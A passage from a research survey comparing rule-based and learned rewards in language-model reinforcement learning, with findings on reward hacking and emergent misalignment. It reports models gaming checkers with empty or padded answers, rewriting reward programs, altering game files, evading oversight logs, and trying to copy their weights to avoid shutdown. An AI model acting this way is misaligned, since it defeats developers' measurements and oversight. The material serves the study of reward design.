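The team fixed it by adding a learned reward model. They now penalize an answer that passes the checks if its learned score is below the average for a teacher model's answers to the same prompt. Pyatkin and colleagues had used one threshold for every prompt. A per-prompt threshold is fairer when some requests are harder to answer well, because it compares an answer with what a good model could write for that prompt.

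With this correction, accuracy on a Russian version of IFEval rose from 78.7% to 82.7%. Answer quality, as scored by LLM judges, rose from 92.45 to 94.88 on a public Russian benchmark but fell from 66.00 to 64.34 on a benchmark built from the company's own traffic. The correction therefore seems to have prevented a general collapse in quality, but not a small loss on the requests the company cared about most. The deployed model combines the weights of this version with those of two others, one trained for general quality and one for using software tools. It scored 69.57 on the company's benchmark but 79.9% on the Russian IFEval, so most of the gain in IFEval accuracy was lost when the models were combined.

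The tool-using version learned a different exploit, calling a tool whenever it was uncertain. Its reward required an exact match with the correct action. Tsymboi and colleagues left the reward unchanged and added examples in which none of the available tools was relevant, so calling a tool earned nothing. This remedy works when the checker is accurate but the training prompts make one kind of answer correct too often.

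*GLM-5* (2026) describes an exploit by a model trained to write presentation slides as HTML. One set of rules scored features of the code, such as spacing, colours and fonts. Another scored the size and position of each element in the rendered slide, and a third checked for abnormal areas of white space. The model learned to satisfy these rules by cutting off content that was too long and manipulating the spacing, without improving the layout.

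The team repaired the drawing program so that these tricks no longer raised the score. The share of pages with the required 16:9 shape then rose from 40% to 92% over the whole training process. That figure is a poor measure of whether people like the slides, but human evaluators also preferred the new model's slides to those of the older GLM-4.5 in 67.5% of comparisons. The new model's advantage was smallest in layout, at 57.5%, even though many of the rules concerned layout. The two models differ in much more than these rewards, so the comparison can't show how much the rules helped.

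### Jais 3 and a reward made only of rules

T-Tech used a learned model to stop empty answers. The developers of Jais 3, a family of Arabic-centred models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters, tried to stop them with more rules. *Jais 3* (2026) gives the whole reward for instruction following, including the weights. It starts with the share of constraints that the answer meets and subtracts four penalties:

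- up to 0.4 for repetition, based on the worst of four measures: how far one word dominates, repeated word sequences, duplicated sentences, and how much a compression program can shrink the text
- up to 0.3 for being too short, if the answer meets at least 80% of its constraints
- up to 0.2 for letters in the wrong script, such as Latin letters in an Arabic answer
- up to 0.1 for being too long, normally above 1,200 words

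Severe failures also cap the reward. It can't exceed −0.5 for extreme repetition, −0.25 for a response that hits the token limit, or 0 for substantial use of the wrong script. An answer that meets every constraint but is less than about a third of the minimum length is capped at 0.2. If the prompt doesn't set a length, the program estimates the minimum from the kind of text the user asked for.

The shortness penalty is 0.3 times the square of the fraction by which a response falls short of the minimum word count. The table applies the formula to a prompt with one constraint and a 100-word minimum, assuming no other penalty applies.

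| Answer | Constraint | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 150 words that answer the request | Met | 1.00 |
| 150 varied words on another subject | Met | 1.00 |
| 40 words | Met | 0.89 |
| 10 words | Met | 0.20 |
| 150 words that answer the request | Missed | 0 |

The rules remove most of the reward for very short answers, such as "config" in Yoon and colleagues' experiment. But a 10-word answer still earns more than a full answer that misses the constraint. This situation isn't rare, because about two-thirds of the instruction-following entries in the main training mixture come from a set with one constraint per prompt. The second row shows a bigger gap in the rules, because none of them compares the answer with the request.

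The team knew about this weakness in constraint checkers. When they prepared instruction-following examples for the earlier fine-tuning stage, they had an LLM reject responses that ignored the request, which was the most common failure it found. The reinforcement learning reward has no such check. The model may still answer properly because fine-tuning has taught it to, and it would be unusual for it to start writing fluent text on the wrong subject. An on-topic answer with little substance is a more likely exploit.

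Some checkers also rejected good answers. Translating English prompts into Arabic sometimes left a keyword check that still required the English word, so the developers removed prompts whose checks they couldn't restore. For two tasks with reference answers, grammatical analysis and adding vowel marks, they scored each reference against itself and discarded any that earned less than 0.99. Other developers could copy this simple test, which detects rewards that reject a known good answer but not those that accept a bad one.

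The final Jais 3 models rarely get stuck repeating themselves. The team sampled 9,183 responses from each version at low temperatures, which make loops more likely, and counted those that repeated a passage at least four times in a row. Averaged over the six models, the rate fell from 13.8% after fine-tuning to 1.2% after a separate training stage that made the model less likely to choose the word that starts a loop, and then to 0.6% after reinforcement learning.

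Training on rule-based rewards therefore didn't bring the loops back, but the repetition penalty may not be the reason. The rewards score only the final answer, and a model that loops during its reasoning never reaches one, so it already loses the reward for a correct solution or a satisfied constraint. A training run without the penalty would show whether it made a difference. The same loop detector also selected the examples for the separate stage and measured that stage's success, so repetition in slightly different words could go undetected in both steps.

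### Length penalties in current models

Length is the surface feature that turns up most often in these reports. In T-Tech's general-quality training, a length rule corrected a learned reward. The learned model preferred long answers, and an 8-billion-parameter test model exploited this by asking itself extra questions and answering them. The team responded by comparing each answer's length with that of a larger model's answer to the same prompt. If R is the learned score, the new reward is

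R × (1 − α)

where α has the same sign as R and grows from 0 to 1 in size as the answer goes from 10% to 30% over the comparison length. (The printed formula would apply the full penalty even to an answer of equal length, but the paper's description of the limits as deviations implies this version.) An answer that is 20% too long has its score cut from 2 to 1 if the score is positive and from −2 to −3 if it is negative. Without the sign rule, the same penalty would move −2 up to −1 and reward bad answers for being long.

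Tsymboi and colleagues also raised the KL coefficient from 0.001 to 0.01. With the length rule alone, the test model scored 82.66 on the public Russian benchmark with 1,274 tokens per answer. With both changes, it scored 86.02 with 1,220 tokens. A model trained with DPO scored 85.13 but used 2,064 tokens. The length rule worked alongside a score for the content, so the model couldn't earn a high reward just by being brief.

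*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) penalises length only in successful answers, and only when the success rate on a question is above a threshold. The target length is a chosen percentile of the successful answers' lengths, so one lucky guess is less likely to set it than in ShorterBetter, which used the shortest correct answer. The target can still fall as the model's answers get shorter. But if the cuts start to cause mistakes, the success rate on that question can drop below the threshold, which switches off the penalty. The developers found that the penalty improved generalisation and slowed the growth in tokens. They also penalise format violations and faulty tool calls, applying these penalties to the part of the response that contains the error.

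According to *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026), NVIDIA (2025) adjusts the reward separately for the length of the reasoning and the length of the final answer. If the adjustment used only their combined length, a model could offset long reasoning by shortening the answer that the user reads.

DeepSeek trains different specialists for three levels of reasoning effort, each with its own length penalty and token limit, so the company doesn't have to choose one trade-off between tokens and accuracy for every user. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on the previous model, attributes a limit on that model's performance to a "length constraint reward model" and reports further improvement without the restriction. The name suggests that this may have been a learned model rather than a plain token count.

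A model can also learn to write less when no reward depends on length. DeepSeek's training system sometimes interrupts a response partway through. If it restarted interrupted responses from scratch, short ones would be more likely to finish. With a 5% chance of interruption per 1,000 tokens, for example, a 1,000-token response would finish 95% of the time and a 10,000-token response only 60% of the time. The finished responses would include too many short ones, and training on them would make the model briefer. The system described in *DeepSeek-V4* avoids this by saving every token as the model writes it and resuming from the same place.

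## Comparisons with learned rewards in stability, cost and ease of inspection

T-Tech had to correct both its constraint checkers and its learned reward, and other developers have found faults in both kinds of reward. In direct comparisons, rule-based metrics are often more stable than learned rewards, but mainly on tasks with a known answer or a good reference text.

### BLEU against a learned reward model

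*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested BLEU, a word-overlap score designed for translation, on general requests, where it seems a poor reward because many different answers can be good. The researchers took 889 pairs of chatbot answers in which a user had preferred one to the other, and had several language models write reference answers to the same prompts. They then counted how often each scorer gave the preferred answer the higher score.

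| Scorer | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference from a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model | 60.9% |
| Always the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, references from five strong models | 74.2% |
| Learned reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Learned reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

(The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the largest model.) Each figure has a margin of error of about three points, so BLEU with five references is close to the learned models.

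This result is much better than the correlation of about 0.30 that Böhm and colleagues found between BLEU and ratings of news summaries. If scores and ratings follow a normal distribution, a metric with that correlation picks the better of two texts only about 60% of the time. The chatbot pairs were probably easier to rank, because Chang and colleagues left out every pair the user had called a tie.

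BLEU's agreement with users depends heavily on the references. With poor ones, BLEU did worse than choosing the longer answer. Long references also lowered agreement, because most of their phrases have no match in either answer. Gemini's references were 4.5 times as long as the answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's were only 1.6 times as long, and with them BLEU agreed with users over 72% of the time. Agreement was lowest on mathematics and reasoning, where two correct solutions may share few words.

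Chang and colleagues then used BLEU as the reward in GRPO. They trained three models on 5,000 prompts, with eight answers per prompt, and compared them with models trained using the smaller learned reward model. The table gives the average score on four benchmarks, all graded by an LLM judge.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
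| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Learned reward | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Imitating the references | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

BLEU nearly matched the learned reward on two models and slightly beat it on the third. But ordinary fine-tuning on the same references, for the same number of steps, did at least as well on the Qwen models (last row). A developer who has good references can therefore get most of the benefit without a reward.

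Training with BLEU may produce more factually accurate answers than training with the learned reward. On an automatic measure, claims in the BLEU-trained model's answers were better supported on two of three question sets and about equally supported on the third. The measure does not assess whether those claims answer the question.

Two of the paper's co-authors also compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written each. One rated the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good as the learned-reward model's in 67.5% of pairs, and the other did so in 52.5%. Both figures include ties, so the second annotator strictly preferred the learned-reward model's answer in the remaining 47.5%. The annotators agreed only moderately. The results are consistent with the models being roughly equal, but they don't rule out a modest difference either way.

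None of these models produced the broken endings that Paulus and colleagues got from ROUGE. Modern models start from much better text, and BLEU is also harder to raise with stray words. Once a text is as long as the reference, an extra word raises the single-word part of BLEU only if its chance of matching exceeds the current share of matching words. For ROUGE, the chance only had to exceed half the current score. BLEU also counts longer phrases, and "In. . And." is unlikely to match any.

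The training results still depended on the references. In shorter runs on 1,000 prompts, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 45.3 with the references that came with the dataset, about half of them written by people, and 42.4 with Claude's. With Gemini's it averaged only 34.6, almost the same as with no training. Gemini's references averaged 670 tokens, but training cut answers off at 512, so BLEU's penalty for short text may have outweighed the rest of the signal.

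### Gains that the reward did not cause

The table includes a random-reward row because *Spurious Rewards* (2025) reported that random rewards can improve the mathematical reasoning of Qwen2.5-Math models, though not of Llama or OLMo models. Training seems to bring out strategies that the Qwen models already have. A better test score after training on a metric is therefore weak evidence that the metric measures anything useful, especially if the experiment uses only Qwen models.

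In *BLEUBERI*, training with a random reward raised the larger Qwen model's score by one point and lowered the smaller one's by more than four. Training with BLEU raised them by about 10 and 4 points respectively, so those gains seem to come from the references. Most of the experiments on readability, length and constraint checkers have no random-reward control.

Learned rewards have a similar problem with length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) trained models on a reward that depended only on length, and this reproduced most of the improvement that learned reward models had given over ordinary fine-tuning. A learned reward can therefore depend on a surface feature as heavily as a rule does, without anyone having written that rule down. The result doesn't make length a good reward, since a judge who likes long answers will also rate the resulting model highly.

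### Rejected answers and hacked checkers in mathematics

Fragments or filler are unlikely to earn reward when the final answer is checked against a known one, but the checker may reject a correct answer written in a different form, such as 90° instead of 0.5π or 180 minutes instead of 3 hours.

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three common checkers on the output of a strong reasoning model. More than 99% of the answers that passed were correct, but the checkers rejected about 14% of the correct answers, and 22% on the hardest of the four datasets. These rejections became more common as the models got stronger, because stronger models solve problems with more complicated answers.

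A language model can recheck the answers that the rules reject. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with and without this second check and measured its average score on six mathematics tests.

| Source of the reward | Best average score | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 55.0 | Stable |
| Rules, then a general 1.5-billion-parameter model | 57.3 | Stable |
| Rules, then the same model fine-tuned to check answers | 55.6 | Hacked, then collapsed |

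Fine-tuning made the second checker more accurate on ordinary answers. It recognised 62% of the correct answers that the rules had rejected, up from 49%, and made fewer false acceptances. But after about 450 training steps, the reward surged while GPT-4o's assessment of the policy's answers got worse. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol such as "{" or with long stretches of gibberish, which the fine-tuned checker accepted.

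Huang and colleagues then tried 13 kinds of fake answer on a range of model-based checkers. Empty symbols fooled the fine-tuned checker 29.5% of the time and the general model 23.6% of the time, although the policy had never exploited the general model during training. The team suggests that the policy wasn't strong enough to find the flaw. A checker that gives stable training with one policy may therefore still be exploited by another.

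Not all learned checkers fail this way. One that gives its verdict without first writing out its reasoning accepted hardly any of the fake answers. In a full training run, its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment. On these results, rules were a safe choice but not the best one. The 2.3-point gap between the first two rows is roughly how much the rules lost by rejecting correct answers.

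DeepSeek-AI used rule-based rewards for the reasoning tasks of DeepSeek-R1 because, it said, neural reward models are prone to hacking in large-scale training, and retraining them takes more computing power and complicates the process. But it used a learned reward for helpfulness on general requests. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* shows one run in which this reward rose over several hundred steps while the model got worse at Codeforces programming problems.

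The example is weaker evidence against learned rewards than it seems, because the helpfulness model wasn't meant to judge programming. Xie and colleagues found that a length penalty, which is a rule, can also lower accuracy while its own score improves. The stronger argument for rules is that a correct check of the program's output would have detected the decline.

### LLM judges and rubrics

LLM judges can assess much more than a formula can, but they often favour long answers. *RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of scoring answers when training two models on a mixture of mathematics, programming, translation and chat. In the first, GPT-5 graded every answer. The second used scores that the researchers had picked for each task: exact answers for mathematics, test cases for code, BLEU plus a learned score for translation, and a learned reward model for chat. In the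 third, called RLAR, GPT-5 chose or wrote a scoring tool for each prompt, either a program or a learned model.

| Reward | Llama-3.1-8B: score | Llama: length | Qwen3-8B: score | Qwen: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8 | 153 | 29.1 | 1,064 |
| GPT-5 as judge | 39.9 | 203 | 45.9 | 1,462 |
| Scores picked by the team | 33.6 | 77 | 44.4 | 693 |
| RLAR | 41.7 | 142 | 47.2 | 986 |

Feng and colleagues write that models trained on GPT-5's grades produced outputs 30% longer than models trained on partly rule-based rewards, but by their own averages the outputs were 43% and 48% longer than RLAR's and more than twice as long as those of the second version. The extra length may not all be padding, since the models trained on GPT-5's grades did best on the chat test. But GPT-5 also graded that test, so the result doesn't show whether people would want the longer answers.

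Rule-based rewards weren't always better here. Training on the scores the team picked left Llama worse overall than no training, and its accuracy on school arithmetic fell from 60.5% to 42.4% even though the arithmetic reward checked the answer exactly. An accurate reward for each task doesn't guarantee a good result from training on the mixture.

Learned rewards also failed to enforce requirements that one line of code could check. Two of the mathematics datasets required different formats for the final answer. When trained with each of three learned reward models, Qwen3-8B came to use one format for both datasets and scored zero on the one that required the other format.

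Many developers now try to make LLM judges more predictable with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for each prompt. The judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. People can read the criteria as they would a rule, but a language model applies them.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the policy had just begun to satisfy according to its judge and measured the share that three frontier models all judged unmet.

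| Judge used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, the policy was mostly learning to earn undeserved credit. The model's score on a separate medical benchmark also fell, losing a quarter of its gain between its peak at step 200 and step 450. Before training, the weak judge had agreed with the frontier models on 83% of medical criteria, so reasonable accuracy at the start did little to prevent this.

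Both judges wrongly gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied a required point without stating it, or was merely on the right topic. Each kind of mistake accounted for about a third of the cases. Accepting anything on the right topic is close to what a word-overlap score does.

Even with a better judge, training made answers more complete but less factually correct, less concise and less relevant. Strong judges preferred the trained model when they had the rubric, but preferred the original when they didn't. Many of the criteria require only that something be present, so a longer answer has more chances to meet them. Lian and colleagues' emotion-listing model padded its lists for the same reason, although its reward was a fixed calculation.

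The two kinds of reward therefore tend to fail in different but related ways. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts the explicit rule-gaming that appears when programs assign the reward with the flattery, self-praise and wordiness that appear when rubric judges do. The second group is harder to spot, since a padded and confident answer looks more like a good one than "config" does. One proposed remedy, *Rubric Dropout* (2026), leaves out a random part of the rubric at each step so that a fixed template can't reliably satisfy it.

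### What a score costs

Chang and colleagues timed their scorers on one answer at a time.

| Scorer | Time per answer |
|---|---|
| BLEU, fastest program | 0.8 ms |
| BLEU, program used in training | 4.8 ms |
| Learned reward model, 8 billion parameters | 39.3 ms |
| Learned reward model, 27 billion parameters | 73.2 ms |

Their claim that BLEU can be 48 times faster refers to the fastest BLEU program. The one they trained with was about eight times faster than the smaller reward model. At these speeds, scoring the 40,000 answers in one of their main runs would take about 3 minutes with BLEU and 26 minutes with the reward model. Scoring many answers at once would probably narrow the gap. The 23-minute difference is minor, and a developer may care more about memory, since the reward model's 8 billion parameters take up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes each.

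BLEU also needs references. Generating them with Claude for 50,000 prompts cost $237, or just under half a cent each. If each reference is used to score eight answers, that is about 0.06 cents per score. But Chang and colleagues got their best results by training on the 5,000 prompts with the lowest initial scores, and finding those prompts requires references for all 50,000. A developer who bought all the references from Claude would pay about 0.6 cents for each of the 40,000 answers scored in training. The team avoided this expense in its main runs by using existing references. FKGL, token counts and language identifiers don't need references.

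LLM judges cost much more. In the experiments by Feng and colleagues, 80 training steps with GPT-5 as the judge used about 120 million paid input and output tokens and more than 288 GPU-hours. RLAR used 23.7 million tokens and 72 GPU-hours, because GPT-5 mostly chose tools instead of grading each answer. Mahmoud and colleagues note that their strong judge is much more expensive to run than their weak one, which is partly why weak judges remain common.

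Using a small model to check only what the rules reject is a compromise that takes less compute. In the mathematics experiments, it added 25.7% to the training time, and the rules-only version remained less accurate even when given more computing time.

Some rule-based rewards are slow, however. DeepSeek-AI's include running programs the model has written. These runs need no GPU memory, but they take long enough that the company does them in parallel with other stages of training so that they don't hold up training.

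### Attacking the reward before training

Developers can read a rule-based reward and look for exploits in it before training a model on it. One way to do this is fuzzing, a standard software test that feeds a program many awkward inputs to see where it fails. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies fuzzing to programs that check mathematics answers, computer code, and tool calls (a model's structured requests to other software).

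The method generates wrong answers of known kinds, such as a correct number followed by a contradictory conclusion. It runs each one through the checker and a stricter version, and lists those that only the original accepts. A mathematics checker that took the first number anywhere in the text as the answer passed 100 of 120 wrong answers. Requiring a marked final answer cut this to 28, and comparing numbers more exactly cut it to zero.

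Ray both planted these faults and wrote the tests, so the figures mainly show that the method finds the kinds of faults it looks for. He didn't train a language model on the faulty checkers, but a simple search through ready-made answer templates found an exploit within two tries in 94 of 100 mathematics trials.

Ray's test of existing software is more informative. It included math-verify, one of the three checkers that Huang and colleagues had found to be more than 99% precise on ordinary answers. On a deliberately awkward set, math-verify passed 10 of 60 wrong answers. All ten contained the right number in running text but lacked a proper final answer, so whether math-verify was wrong to pass them depends on what the developer requires. A stricter checker rejected all ten and still accepted all 40 correct answers.

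A checker can also pass such a test without detecting the faults. One program for validating tool calls rejected all 80 faulty calls because it couldn't parse their format. The test contained no correct calls, so it didn't expose the problem.

### A reward tested in this way

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, tried to exploit their own reward before using it. They had fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek and wanted to use reinforcement learning to fix its remaining faults. The model left out the requested answer line in 24.1% of responses, sometimes put its answer in the reasoning section, and often ignored an instruction to reason in English.

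The reward used no learned model or judge. It checked the numerical answer, the answer line, the language of the reasoning, whether the response finished within the token limit, and whether it followed an explicit instruction about language. The team wrote 28 attacks on it, including fluent filler, the same filler at ten times the length, lists of possible answers, and English text hidden in code blocks.

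While building the attacks, the team found three exploits in the draft. In one, fluent Greek reasoning with no calculation got full marks. The team therefore required the reasoning to include an intermediate value other than the answer. They chose not to set a minimum length because padding could have satisfied it.

Rereading the code revealed another error. Greek uses a full stop to separate thousands and a comma for decimals, but the scoring program followed the English convention, so it read "114.200" as 114.2 and marked a correct answer wrong. It could also turn "3,5" into 35. The error affected only 5 of 1,100 mathematics answers, but the program had already produced every accuracy figure in the study, and no test written in English would have caught the mistake.

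The team then trained four versions on the same 2,000 prompts, changing only the reward.

| Reward | No answer line | Answer in the reasoning | Obeys "reason in English" | Reasons in Greek by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.1% | 3.53% | 44.8% | 98.0% |
| Random | 22.1% | 3.61% | 44.1% | 98.1% |
| Answer, format and finishing | 2.5% | 0.00% | 48.8% | 98.2% |
| With the language reward | 5.6% | 0.04% | 45.9% | 98.0% |
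| With the instruction reward | 2.8% | 0.02% | 53.9% | 98.3% |

The random reward changed almost nothing, so the improvements in format came from what the rules measured. The instruction reward raised compliance with the language instruction by 9.1 points, less than the 15 points the team had set in advance as the threshold for success. Accuracy rose from 73.7% to about 77% in the three main versions, but the team doesn't count this as a gain because changing only the random seed had moved the score by up to 7.7 points in earlier fine-tuning runs.

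The model also kept reasoning in Greek without a language reward, whereas the Ukrainian model switched to English. The Greek model had learned to reason in Greek from a large set of fine-tuning examples, and its reinforcement learning was brief.

This is good evidence that simple rules can fix simple, checkable faults without producing empty text. The evidence for the attacks is weaker because the team trained each version only once and never trained one on the draft reward, so nobody knows whether the policy would have found the three exploits.

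### What readable code leaves hidden

The code of a rule-based metric shows which features it rewards, and a little arithmetic shows which text would score highest. Before training, anyone can work out that FKGL gives its best grade to one-word sentences, or see that the reward for medical explanations never uses the patient's question. By contrast, Huang and colleagues had to test their fine-tuned checker to learn that it accepted "{", and they thought to test that input only because a policy had already used it.

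Repairs to a rule-based metric are also easier to control. Adding a condition to the program changes a known set of scores, and the developer can rerun every earlier attack to check the result. Fine-tuning a learned checker can change its behaviour in unexpected ways. In the mathematics study, misleading opening phrases fooled the checker 35.0% of the time after fine-tuning, up from 21.7%.

Reading the code of a rule-based reward doesn't show which exploits a policy will find. Egashira and colleagues' "Certainly" and "python" checkers were nearly the same program, but the "python" checker did far more damage, which a reader of the code would have had no reason to expect.

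Attack tests also can't show whether the reward receives the right data. In a pilot run, the instruction reward of Kirouane and Petrocheilos never received the instructions. It scored every output zero on that part and reported no error, so the run tested a different version of the reward from the one intended. All 28 attack tests could still have passed, because they checked the reward program and not the pipeline that feeds it. The training software now won't start if the instructions are missing, and it checks at the end of the run that they reached the reward.

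The largest gap in inspecting a rule-based metric is that its rules can't reveal qualities it was never meant to measure. Reading a grammar checker's rules can't show how much a reader learns from the text, and a training record alone can't separate errors the metric accepted from correct outputs. Checking for either requires a person to read the outputs, or at least a measure from outside the reward, such as the second parser in *SAGA*. Rules do make it easier to decide which outputs to read. Kirouane and Petrocheilos stored every response with its score on each part of the reward, so they could trace a suspicious total to the part that produced it and then to the words that had earned it.

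## Whether learning to game simple metrics changes behaviour elsewhere

A model that learns to game one simple, harmless metric could start to game others, or to misbehave in ways unrelated to metrics. Researchers call such unrelated misbehaviour emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to an experiment in which fine-tuning GPT-4o on only insecure code led it to suggest violence as a way to make quick money.

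Both effects have appeared in models trained to imitate written examples of gaming. It is unknown whether reinforcement learning on text metrics also produces them, because nobody seems to have trained a policy on a readability formula, a token count or a constraint checker and then tested it for misalignment.

### Imitating harmless gaming

Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *School of Reward Hacks*, built a dataset of 1,073 short dialogues covering 35 low-stakes tasks. In each, the user asks for something, such as an email, a readable summary or a piece of code, and explains how they will score it. The score might depend on polite phrases, short sentences or a few unit tests (small programs that check whether code works). The assistant replies with poor work that scores well. To give an invented example, a user who asks for a readable summary and rewards short sentences might get "Sea.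 Salt. Rain. Rock."

GPT-4o generated the dialogues, and a GPT-4o judge removed any in which the assistant lied or gave dangerous advice. The team then fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B to imitate the replies, and trained control models on examples without reward hacking.

The gaming carried over to new metrics. The team ran seven tests, which included repeating a key phrase for reward, choosing between human graders and rewriting the reward program. The trained models scored above both comparison models on five. They tended to prefer graders who knew less and to write reward programs that gave the maximum score to anything.

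In another test, GPT-4.1 played chess through a computer's command line, where it could win by altering the game's files. After training on the dialogues, it tried this in 94% of games, even when the prompt didn't suggest it. But when the prompt did ask for a hack, the model's success rate fell from 27% before training to 8% after. The control model had a similar problem, which the team attributes to training on single replies.

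The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 also misbehaved when there was no score to raise. Taylor and colleagues asked it open-ended questions, such as what it would do if it ruled the world or was about to be shut down, and had GPT-4o rate each reply from 0 to 100. They counted a reply as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment or above 70 for resisting shutdown. In some replies, the model planned a dictatorship or encouraged a user to poison her husband. It generally misbehaved less often than models trained on insecure code or harmful medical advice, but it was more likely to try to copy its weights to avoid deletion.

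Training GPT-4.1 on the coding examples alone did not produce the wider misalignment, which appeared only with a broad mixture that included tasks such as over-optimised poetry. The simple text metrics therefore seem to matter, although this comparison can't separate their effect from that of the variety of tasks. The gaming and the misalignment both persisted when the team heavily diluted the examples with ordinary dialogues.

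It's less clear what the models had learned. Because the user always names the metric, a model could get the same scores by following either "do whatever raises the score" or "do whatever the scoring instructions mention". The researchers accept that the dataset doesn't distinguish between these rules. On some questions, the trained models were worse than the original at avoiding a behaviour that the prompt said would lose them reward. A model that only pursued reward would have avoided it, so part of the transfer may be a habit of echoing the stated criterion.

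The misalignment may also come from training on odd answers. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports on a model fine-tuned on harmless aesthetic preferences. Of its 918 coherent answers to the usual open-ended questions, 54 (5.88%) counted as misaligned, compared with 4.01% in an earlier study that used deliberately misaligned code. Taylor and colleagues' control data rule out fine-tuning itself as the cause, but not the oddness of the training answers. A control set of careless answers that don't raise any score would help settle this.

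### From minor harm to serious harm

In *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises to high-harm reward hacking*, Dunn and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that learns to cheat when little is at stake will also cheat when people could get hurt. They used language models to generate 8,993 tasks. Each prompt describes a job, lists the available commands and explains exactly how the reward is calculated.

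In one task, a drone surveys a fire-damaged warehouse and earns a point for each hot spot it finds. It can earn more by starting fires with its welding torch. A program then searches the drone's log for any use of the torch, but one of the available commands deletes those entries. The model replies with a list of commands, and another program checks whether the reply is a successful hack.

The team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on about 750 replies that earned the maximum reward in tasks where cheating does little harm, such as sending an unauthorised phone notification. They then tested it on tasks where cheating does serious harm and the model has to get past some form of oversight.

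| Training tasks | Successful hacks before | Successful hacks after |
|---|---|---|
| Minor harm, half with oversight | 28% | 78% |
| Minor harm, none with oversight | 23% | 50% |

The second row is more surprising because the training examples never involved evading oversight. The two starting figures seem to be for the same model on the same kind of task, so the five-point gap between them is probably noise. GPT-4.1-mini changed less than GPT-4.1 after the mixed training, and showed no significant change when its training tasks had no oversight.

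The dataset also includes tasks in which honest work earns the highest reward, which help distinguish a model that follows the reward from one that behaves badly everywhere. Dunn and colleagues conclude that general misalignment is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the trained models did not consistently misbehave on these tasks. However, when contractors checked a sample, only 16 of 25 tasks that rewarded honest work functioned as intended, compared with 22 of 25 that rewarded cheating.

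This study is further from simple text metrics than *School of Reward Hacks*. Its prompts make clear that the hack is unethical and forbidden, so the model practised breaking explicit rules for reward, whereas a model that writes short sentences to score well on a metric breaks no such rule.

### Why a readability reward may teach something else

In both studies, the model is given the scoring method before it answers. A policy trained on FKGL is never shown the formula, so it can start writing in fragments without representing a grader, let alone trying to fool one. Its output might match a reply from *School of Reward Hacks* word for word even if it has learned only to write short sentences.

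Some evidence suggests that the circumstances of a hack affect what a model learns from it. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) used GRPO to train Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that honest solutions would fail. The system prompt described two ways to cheat, which were exiting the program before the tests ran and writing the expected outputs into the code. The model became more misaligned only in runs where it learned to cheat, as measured by tests in which it could, for example, blackmail someone or frame a colleague.

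The team then repeated the training with inoculation prompting, adding a line to the prompt that said reward hacking was acceptable in this case. The models still cheated, but their misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. If permission matters this much, a policy that drifts into writing fragments without breaking any rule may also be at lower risk of misalignment. However, this inference extends a result about code to prose, and the mechanism is uncertain.

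Stating the permission in advance didn't reduce misalignment. Jose and Stastny trained another copy on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. In interviews, this copy's answers were favourable to reward hacking, even under challenge. After reinforcement learning it was more misaligned, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the models without the documents. So even if a model's answers describe gaming a metric as harmless, a developer can't assume that learning to game one won't affect the model's behaviour elsewhere.

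Constraint checkers resemble the tasks in *School of Reward Hacks* more than FKGL does, because the prompt states the constraint. Goldstein and colleagues' model answered "China" to a request for a chapter of history, an exchange that could almost have come from that dataset. One difference is that the user asked for both the chapter and the constraint, and didn't say that only the constraint would count. If gaming text metrics does have wider effects, they are still most likely to appear in models trained on constraint checkers.

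Imitation could also enter later, because developers often train new models on the outputs of older ones, a process called distillation. According to *Countdown-Code*, models can pick up reward hacking when as little as 1% of such data contains it. A policy might come to give hollow answers without learning anything broader, but a second model trained to imitate those answers would be in much the same position as the models Taylor and colleagues trained.

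### Reinforcement learning on other rewards

Experiments with reinforcement learning on tasks other than writing give mixed results. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b learned to cheat on a varied set of programming tasks, and then cheated more often on unfamiliar ones, including tasks from *School of Reward Hacks*. Yet they showed almost no misalignment on six tests, except for one that Kimi had sometimes failed before training. Both models become misaligned after fine-tuning on misaligned examples, so the training method seems to explain the difference. The runs may also have been too short or too narrow to show an effect.

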